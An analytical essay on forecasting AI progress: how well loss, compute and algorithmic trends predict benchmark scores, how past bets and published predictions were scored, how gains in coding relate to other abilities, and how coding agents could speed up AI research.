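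Loss predicts scores better within a short period. The five Claude models between Fable 5 and the November model, released and unreleased, all score within 3.5 points of a straight line drawn between those two. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, that line gives a score of about 151, which is 10 points too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The relation between loss and ability probably holds while a developer's later training stays much the same, and shifts when that training improves.

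Image models can also improve without a change in loss, because choosing the best of several images or rewriting the prompts can raise their scores without changing the network that generates the images.

### Better algorithms

A scaling law also assumes a fixed training method. As methods improve, a given amount of computing power produces a better model. Ho and colleagues estimated this effect with

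$$\text{capability}=k\ln C+b$$

where $k$ is how much ability extra computing power buys and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated $k$ from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the developers used the same data and methods, so the differences in ability come mainly from computing power. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among frontier models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, every year.

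This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, because the exponential magnifies small errors in $k$. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20.

"Algorithms" here includes better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public training methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year.

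One would expect this figure to be lower than Ho and colleagues' because the experiment covered only pretraining and published methods, and its largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model takes. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements yield large gains only in large runs. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and fourfold in one of $10^{25}$. If many techniques behave like this, no single yearly factor applies to models of every size.

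Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that recent gains in capability had come mostly from algorithmic progress, so much so that total training compute is a much poorer guide to capability than pretraining loss. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, notes that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

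In Ho and colleagues' figures, algorithms account for a smaller majority of progress. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and algorithms contributed 0.30 of that. But their data end in 2025 and rely on public estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high for recent models, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests, algorithms account for a larger share.

### When to start from the inputs

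An input-based forecast is most useful when an input's growth is about to change, because a trend line can't anticipate that. On Ho and colleagues' figures, capability rises by 0.55 units a year, and computing power, which grows roughly 4.5-fold a year, contributes about 0.25 of those units. If a shortage of chips or electricity cut that growth to 2.1-fold, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, capability would rise by 0.42 units a year. With their conversion to METR's time horizon, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from 4.1 months to 5.3, while extrapolating past scores would still give 4.1.

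This probably understates the effect. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to run experiments and generate training data. A shortage would therefore slow progress in algorithms as well.

Inputs are also fairly predictable. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation RAND, argue that trends in computing power are useful for forecasting because they follow from the economics of hardware. They also want independent researchers to test the forecasting models built on these trends, because few of the models' predictions can be checked yet.

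Developers have a further advantage because they can measure a new model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them an early indication of its strength. It is less clear what a change in loss means for capabilities. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much.

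The LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of delayed research at once. Anthropic's curve is consistent with a cause specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.031 a year from there to the unreleased November model, only 1.7 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has proposed a different reason for the mismatch between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, which is that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If so, a lower loss need not produce an equal gain on benchmarks that allow long reasoning. Part of the break in OpenAI's curve may also come from the measurement, since OpenAI had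 little unseen code to test on.

Forecasts based on loss would have erred in the other direction over the preceding years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A forecast based on that loss would have predicted near stagnation from 2023 to 2025, but METR's estimated time horizon rose about sixtyfold in that period. A trend line through the time horizons did far better because it included the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so forecasters didn't have to model them.

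The trend line is the better starting point for forecasting coding ability a year ahead, while computing power, data and algorithms help check whether the trend can continue. Image generation has no comparable trend line, so these inputs ought to matter more there. But the curves from OpenAI and Anthropic cover only language models, so outside forecasters must extrapolate from the much smaller image models that researchers have described publicly.

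## Bets and published predictions, and how they turned out

Past predictions directly test forecasting methods if they are clear enough for someone else to grade. A gradable prediction specifies the event, the date, the judge and the number of tries allowed.

*Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) was a question on a prediction market. On 1 December 2023, its author would use the best Midjourney plan under $100 a month to make 20 pictures of an overgrown concrete building with a neon sign reading "Pizza". The question would resolve as Yes if at least 10 pictures spelled the word correctly. In a trial run that March, only one did. The question resolved as No.

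The question's weak point was that it allowed many tries. Its author could also test early, up to once a day, and a single success would have settled it as Yes. If Midjourney had got the word right 30% of the time, it would have had a 5% chance of passing any one test but a 77% chance of passing at least one of 30.

### The bet on compositionality

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was trying to get DALL-E 2 to combine objects as a prompt described. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the shapes and colours but mixed up which went where. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such failures. A commenter called Vitor, who bet him $100, thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, which would be far harder to fix.

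Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. There were five prompts:

1. a stained-glass woman in a library; the raven on her shoulder holds a key in its beak
2. a factory scene in oils, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
3. digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
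5. pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in hand

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would use the best available image model to make ten pictures for each prompt. He would win if at least three of the prompts produced a picture that was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Ten tries helped Alexander a lot, since a model that gets a prompt right one time in five has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries.

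That September he announced that he had already won. By his own count in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Another Google model, PARTI, had succeeded on two prompts. It got a third right in its eleventh picture, but only the first ten counted.

Readers protested that Alexander had judged the pictures too generously, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its raters judge each one. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, which had a sort of globe near its tail, and rejected the rest. Imagen would not generate people, so the pictures showed robots instead, and none of the raters thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts.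 No one mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail, which suggests that Alexander had seen these details partly because he was looking for them. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait the full three years.

Surge AI tried again in January 2024 with five raters and two newer models, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. DALL-E 3 passed on two prompts, with nine good pictures of the cat and two of the farmer. DALL-E 3 also came close on the astronaut, but in one picture the fox was floating free and in another it had no clear lipstick. None of Midjourney's 50 pictures passed.

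By December 2024, people disagreed about how many of the bet's five prompts Google's newer model, Imagen 3, had satisfied. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, counted four, using only four pictures for each prompt. Alexander later counted three, which would still have been enough to win the bet, but no independent judge had ruled on it.

On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, which ended the argument. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won and was willing to call the basketball red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint, a fault that Ge and colleagues also measured in GPT-4o.

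Alexander won the bet, but success took between two and a half and three years, far longer than the few months he originally forecast. His guess that a better language model would solve most of the problem was more accurate, since GPT-4o's image generator was built into one.

### Scoring a forecast

Many people had expected the bet to end sooner. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) drew 85 forecasters, and the site lists their combined forecast as 90% for Yes. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, was the judge, and his January 2024 ruling resolved the question as No.

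The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

A forecast of 90% for something that did not happen scores $(0.9-0)^2=0.81$, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Metaculus does not date the 90% figure, so it may not be the crowd's final forecast, but any forecast in the 86% to 91% range shown beside it would score between 0.74 and 0.83. Alexander reports that users of prediction markets gave the same event 62%, which scores 0.38. Both crowds did worse than they would have by answering 50%, which always scores 0.25.

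Because the score is a squared difference, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. If she exaggerates to 90%, it rises to 0.25.

One bad score proves little, because events that are 90% likely should fail to happen one time in ten, so we need many questions to judge a forecaster. A forecaster who says 90% and is right nine times out of ten averages a score of 0.09. The 2023 contest that included the image bet had 50 questions and about 3,300 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) tested language models as forecasters and reported scores of 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. Those scores are adjusted for question difficulty, so they aren't directly comparable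 with the raw scores above.

### Did five prompts show compositionality?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer can fix particular known failures without fixing the general problem. Marcus also gave GPT-4o a new prompt, for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. Alexander himself had found that a prompt combining the fox, the basketball, the raven and a newspaper headline failed.

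Later results support Marcus on mastery. On GenEval 2, released six months after the bet ended, the best model got 35.8% of pictures entirely right, and Nano Banana got 4% right when the prompt had ten requirements.

The GenEval 2 results give less support to the suspicion that models had just learned the bet's five prompts. Nano Banana, which came out that August, met 84.4% of individual requirements on GenEval 2's new prompts. If a prompt from the bet has six requirements and a model meets each one independently at that rate, 36% of its pictures will be right. Ten tries will then almost certainly include a success, so a model could have won the bet without having seen the prompts. It is harder to explain how GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, because at 36% per picture the chance of that is below 1%. The prompts may have been easier than GenEval 2's, many of which require counting,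 or GPT-4o may have been helped by having seen them before.

Marcus predicted that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. His prediction has held so far: in October 2026, GPT-Image-2.5 met every requirement on only 14.9% of GenOlympiad's prompts, though many of those prompts test calculation or knowledge rather than composition. But the prediction has no judge and doesn't define "easy". Marcus said he found half a dozen failures of GPT-4o in under an hour, which suggests terms that both sides could accept. On 31 December 2027, a critic could get an hour with the best image model and one picture per prompt, and would win if an independent panel agreed on six failures that a person who can draw would have avoided.

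### Coding forecasts for 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Models reached 85% only in 2026.

The size of this miss depends on the starting point. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) starts from 72%, so the score rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about a fifth as much. A commenter in tdo's LessWrong thread put the best score at about 64% when AI 2027 was published and 75% that August, which makes the gain about half as large as predicted. A prediction about a benchmark should state the current score and the scaffold that produced it.

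Across all its quantitative predictions, the group estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Self-grading is normally a reason for suspicion, but the group combined its results in a way that made its predictions look less accurate than a plain average (75%) or the median (84%) would have. It averaged by category because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power.

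The time horizon predictions had mixed results. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's April 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group published, which contained an error. The model forecasts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, for the end of 2026. If METR's November figure of about one working week is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is around 8 hours, nearly four doublings short of that forecast.

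The scenario's authors were not alone in expecting too much of SWE-bench. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
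| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, expert solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly, yet they overestimated only one of the five scores, the one on SWE-bench. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best SWE-bench result to 71.7%. Some forecasters reasoned that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach that level, and that developers worked especially hard on this benchmark. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible and can't fully explain why the forecasts were too high. On Cybench, several forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny, and others didn't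 extrapolate the trend at all.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, but some of those who expected it soonest overestimated progress in coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, one member of its team had his worst result on SWE-bench and two others had theirs on RE-Bench, in each case because they predicted too much progress.

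Some expectations for the time horizon were also too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. METR's figure for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes.

### Time-horizon forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to a result under 15 hours and the same chance to one over about 40. The record then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few hours in case the faster recent pace was real.

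By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. METR soon had trouble measuring the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, because only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

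Faisal reports a horizon of a working week from METR's November update. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was 0.7 doublings too low and her March forecast was 1.3 doublings too high, so the January forecast was closer, although she had abandoned it as too low. METR could still report a longer horizon before the year ends, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take nearly five months.

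We can score percentiles with the Brier formula by turning each one into a yes-or-no question. Cotra's January range implies an 80% chance of a horizon above 15 hours, 50% above 24 and 20% above 40. A final figure of 39 hours would give her an average score of 0.11, and 41 hours would give her 0.31, but the measurement is not precise enough to distinguish the two. The 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler calculated for errors in the human times is larger than the gap between 24 hours and 40. METR also changed the task suite two weeks after Cotra's forecast, and Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%.

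Cotra also forecast that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during the year. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, so the best score rose about a third more than she expected.

A larger panel was more cautious about the horizon. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) between 20 April and 11 May, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

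At METR's original rate, doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 by the end of December, almost exactly what the experts forecast. With the 4.3-month doubling time METR had published in January, it would have reached nearly 6 hours. The panel may not have reasoned this way, but its forecast implied growth no faster than the old trend. The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks, and superforecasters gave 2028. If the estimate of about 8 hours for late 2026 is right, models have already reached that level.

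Some forecasts are almost impossible to grade. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years to decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Timing a person on a decade-long task is impractical, so grading the forecast will depend on estimates of how long the tasks would take. A better test would be to choose a few large programs in advance, set a budget for the agents, and appoint someone to judge the results.

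### Errors that recur

Forecasters have erred in both directions. They were too optimistic about image models in 2023 and about SWE-bench in 2025, then too pessimistic about time horizons in 2026. Lowering every forecast in response to the 2025 misses would therefore have made the 2026 forecasts less accurate. An older collection of 111 Metaculus questions on AI also shows no clear bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too fast.

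Overreacting to the latest result may be a more common mistake. Cotra overestimated results on nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey, though she still came third of 421. The following January she stayed close to the long-run trend, but progress was faster. In March, one strong model led her to raise her forecast at least fourfold, which now looks too high. She relied on a very uncertain measurement, which should have moved her forecast less. She is only one forecaster, though an unusually good one who publishes her reasoning.

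People who want a particular outcome tend to grade it generously. Alexander counted three successes, but Surge AI's raters clearly accepted only one. The same problem can affect a coding forecast if the developer reports its own score using its own scaffold, so the forecast's terms should name an outside evaluator.

Revenue forecasts were too low. The median respondent in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by December, and Cotra forecast about $17 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that the growth rates respondents had in mind would have produced at most $19 billion even from the correct figure. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI alone, which had actual revenue of about $20 billion.

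These revenue forecasts all concern the same few companies in the same year, and several people made more than one of them. The SWE-bench forecasts overlap in the same way. Together, the two sets are closer to two independent surprises than to half a dozen, which is too few to work out how much to adjust the next forecast.

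## What a jump in one domain says about other abilities

A sudden gain in coding is a reason to expect gains in other abilities too, though usually smaller ones. How much smaller depends on the cause. If the model has improved in general, it tends to get better at many things, but extra training on programming tasks may improve little else. Forecasters can't tell which happened from the size of the jump alone, so they need other evidence to decide how far to raise an estimate of general ability.

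### How closely abilities rise together

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this to give each model a single number. Ho and colleagues found that this number explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. When they used it to predict the logarithms of METR's time horizons, it explained 85% of the variation. Most single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough models in common with METR's data.

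Some of the remaining variation looks like specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. SWE-bench Verified and time horizons both measure software skill, but on a small sample, SWE-bench Verified scores predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

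These percentages also overstate how much we can infer about other abilities from a jump in one, because the models span several years in which nearly everything improved. Suppose two abilities both rise with release date but are otherwise unrelated. If the shared rise produces twice the standard deviation in each ability that individual differences do, the correlation between the abilities is $2^2/(2^2+1^2)=0.8$. Yet a model that is unusually good at one ability for its date is no more likely than any other to be unusually good at the second.

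### From a correlation to a prediction

Suppose coding and some other ability have a correlation of 0.6 among models of the same date. If we measure both in standard deviations, the best prediction for the gain in the other ability is the correlation times the gain in coding, so a gain of two standard deviations in coding predicts a gain of $0.6\times2=1.2$ in the other. Actual results scatter around this prediction with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$. If they follow a bell curve, there is a 7% chance that the other ability hasn't improved at all.

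This calculation assumes that the new model improved for the same mixture of reasons as earlier ones, which targeted training makes untrue. We can split the variation in coding scores into a part $V_c$ that coding shares with the other ability and a part $V_s$ that is specific to coding. If both abilities depend equally on the shared part, then

$$\text{expected gain elsewhere}=\text{gain in coding}\times\frac{V_c}{V_c+V_s}$$

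With a correlation of 0.6, $V_c$ is 0.6 and $V_s$ is 0.4. Suppose a developer concentrates on coding, which triples $V_s$ to 1.2. The same gain of two standard deviations then predicts a gain of only $2\times0.6/1.8=0.67$ elsewhere, just over half the earlier prediction.

Nobody outside the company is likely to know $V_s$. But an evaluator with access to the model can run it on a few tests unrelated to code, which is better than any of these calculations.

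### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, with a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For those, METR had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own software tasks, so the individual results are rough. In July 2025 they looked like this:

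| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and maths contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | – | about 20 months |

Outside self-driving, domains differed much more in their time horizons than in how fast those horizons grew. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, which is about how far METR judged computer use to be behind software. A horizon measured on software was therefore a poor guide to the length of task an agent could do in other domains.

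One suggested cause of the short horizons was clumsy tools, since the OSWorld paper traced 75% of failed examples on its test of everyday computer use to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

For some tasks, a time horizon made little sense. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video.

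METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. However, people tend to build benchmarks for tasks that are easy to score, and perhaps for tasks where they expect progress soon. The two most common highly paid occupations in the US, management and nursing, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

Computer use has caught up a good deal since that study. By the end of 2025, the best score on OSWorld was 72.6%, about the same as the 72.4% that people achieved in the original OSWorld paper. Physical work was still far behind. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. The model's horizon on METR's original software suite was 122 minutes, about 60 times as long.

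### Tasks that call for judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that no program can score. One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' work on it useful. How bad this result is depends on how often they would find a colleague's proposal useful. The models had still improved. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR described performance a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and that of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". This bar is apparently lower than being useful to METR.

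In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in September, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 with Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). In LMCA, a model reads a position and a critique of it, then rates the critique on seven points, such as its clarity, its correctness and how successfully it attacks the position. The model scores higher the closer its ratings are to a human expert's. LMCA has 763 critiques of 287 positions, according to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026).

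*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) gives an example of what models get wrong. The position claims to derive a moral obligation from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, since the premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique places the hidden "ought" in the claim that all of her beliefs are true, and all three raters gave it 1.

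The human ratings are judgements too. Cooper supplied 946 of the dataset's 1,458 ratings, so a model can lose marks merely by disagreeing with her. But the raters often agree closely. For example, four of them gave overall marks between 0.27 and 0.35 to a critique of approval voting.

### Do models improve only where a computer can check the answer?

A common explanation for the gap between coding and judgement is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success. Unit tests quickly show which attempts at a program succeeded, but a choice of research direction may take months to evaluate, and experts may still disagree about it. If checkable rewards drive most progress, a jump in coding predicts gains in mathematics and other checkable work but little elsewhere.

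METR's tests of Anthropic's models fit this explanation. In June, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 could solve some hard software tasks that no public model it had evaluated could solve. The same model made poor choices about which success measures and information mattered on a more open-ended research task. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks".

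However, abilities that no program can check have also improved, including the ability to design evaluations. Cooper and colleagues found that models' scores on philosophical arguments aligned well with their general capabilities. Image models have won more and more votes for years, although no program can verify that a picture is pleasing. Developers can collect human preferences and train on those instead, though this costs more.

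Cooper and colleagues also found that extra reasoning before the answer usually didn't help. Reasoning models have improved fastest on checkable tasks, so this finding gives some support to a weaker version of the explanation, in which general ability carries over to judgement but part of the gain from training on checkable tasks does not. However, the models tested in the study are now old.

Judgement tasks differ from coding tasks in other ways. For example, it helps to know what METR already has when designing a useful evaluation for it. A cleaner experiment would give the same judgement tasks to a model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on code and mathematics alone. If the model's judgement improved nearly as much as its coding, that would count against the explanation.

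### The weakness in visual perception

Models may do poorly even when a question has a checkable answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people and have definite answers. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

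The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on an exam built by Kelly and colleagues, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. They chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

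Two other benchmarks from late 2026 support the same conclusion. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models had consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 24 models' 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. Errors of perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces, caused 53% of the failures. Another 41% came from missing something the picture implied without showing it, and only 5% from abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

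A jump in coding that comes from better reasoning should raise an estimate of visual perception only slightly, because faulty reasoning causes few of the errors in visual perception. Better drawing isn't much evidence of better perception either. GPT-6 Astra can draw exactly 35 objects by writing code, which doesn't require the ability to count 35 objects in a photograph.

### Coding gains compared with image gains

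A gain in coding is stronger evidence about general agents than a gain in image quality is, because coding agents and other agents share most of their parts. They can use the same language model and the same loop of tool calls, and both have to find and fix their own mistakes over many steps. A coding agent can also do many other computer tasks, such as searching records or analysing a spreadsheet, by writing a short program. Coding gains are weakest as evidence about work that depends on judgement, sight or physical action.

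A gain in image quality may not involve planning or tool use. Sharper textures and more pleasing colours can come from changes to the network that draws the picture, and that network may have no part in either ability.

Better prompt alignment is more informative about a model's other abilities because it depends partly on understanding language. To draw a red sphere on a blue cube, for example, a model has to work out which colour belongs to which object. GPT-4o got all five prompts in the compositionality bet right soon after OpenAI built image generation into it. On GenOlympiad, GPT-Image-2.5's score more than doubled when a language model rewrote the prompts.

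The GenOlympiad score rose without a change to either model, which is also a reason for caution. A developer can greatly improve prompt alignment by connecting an existing language model to an image generator, without any new ability to understand language. An evaluator can test for this by giving the language model the same problem in words, such as listing the faces of 23 dice that add up to 131. If the new language model does no better than the old one, the jump in the image score is poor evidence of a gain in general ability.

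## From better coding to faster AI research

Building a new AI model takes a great deal of programming, so models that program well can help build their successors. If those successors arrive sooner and program even better, progress can keep speeding up. This possibility is the main reason coding scores matter in estimates of the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes automated AI research among its capability thresholds partly because such research could make every other threat on the list, such as help with biological weapons, develop very quickly.

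Faster progress also leaves less time to respond. If the pace doubles, a capability that was two years away arrives in one. Safety researchers then have half as long to learn how to control it, and governments have half as long to pass a law on it, though AI could speed up their work too.

### The limit set by the remaining tasks

Faster coding speeds up only part of the work. If a share $f$ of research time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

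$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

The time spent on other work limits how much faster coding can speed up research. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding is 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research becomes $1/(0.6+0.04)=1.56$ times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would be only 1.67 times faster.

The limit rises as AI takes over other tasks. Suppose that planning and analysing experiments takes another 35% of the time, and waiting for experiments to run takes the last 25%:

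| Coding (40%) | Planning and analysis (35%) | Waiting (25%) | Research overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× faster | unchanged | unchanged | 1.6× faster |
| 10× | 3× faster | unchanged | 2.5× |
| 10× | 10× | unchanged | 3.1× |
| 10× | 10× | 3× faster | 6.3× |
| 10× | 10× | 10× | 10× |

Research speeds up most when the last slow task does. A forecaster who has seen AI make coding ten times faster with little effect on research could therefore be surprised by how much the next improvement helps. *My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times faster. The formula gives the same overall speedup if engineering is about 35% of the work.

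Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, but faster coding changes what they try. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic researcher, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Economists often allow for such changes with a Cobb-Douglas formula, which raises each input to the power of its share. If researchers still spend 40% of their time coding but produce ten times as much code, their research output rises by a factor of $10^{0.4}$, or 2.5, instead of the 1.56 given by Amdahl's law.

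Kwa (2026), of METR, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful for code written by agents. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

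### METR's assessment of Anthropic

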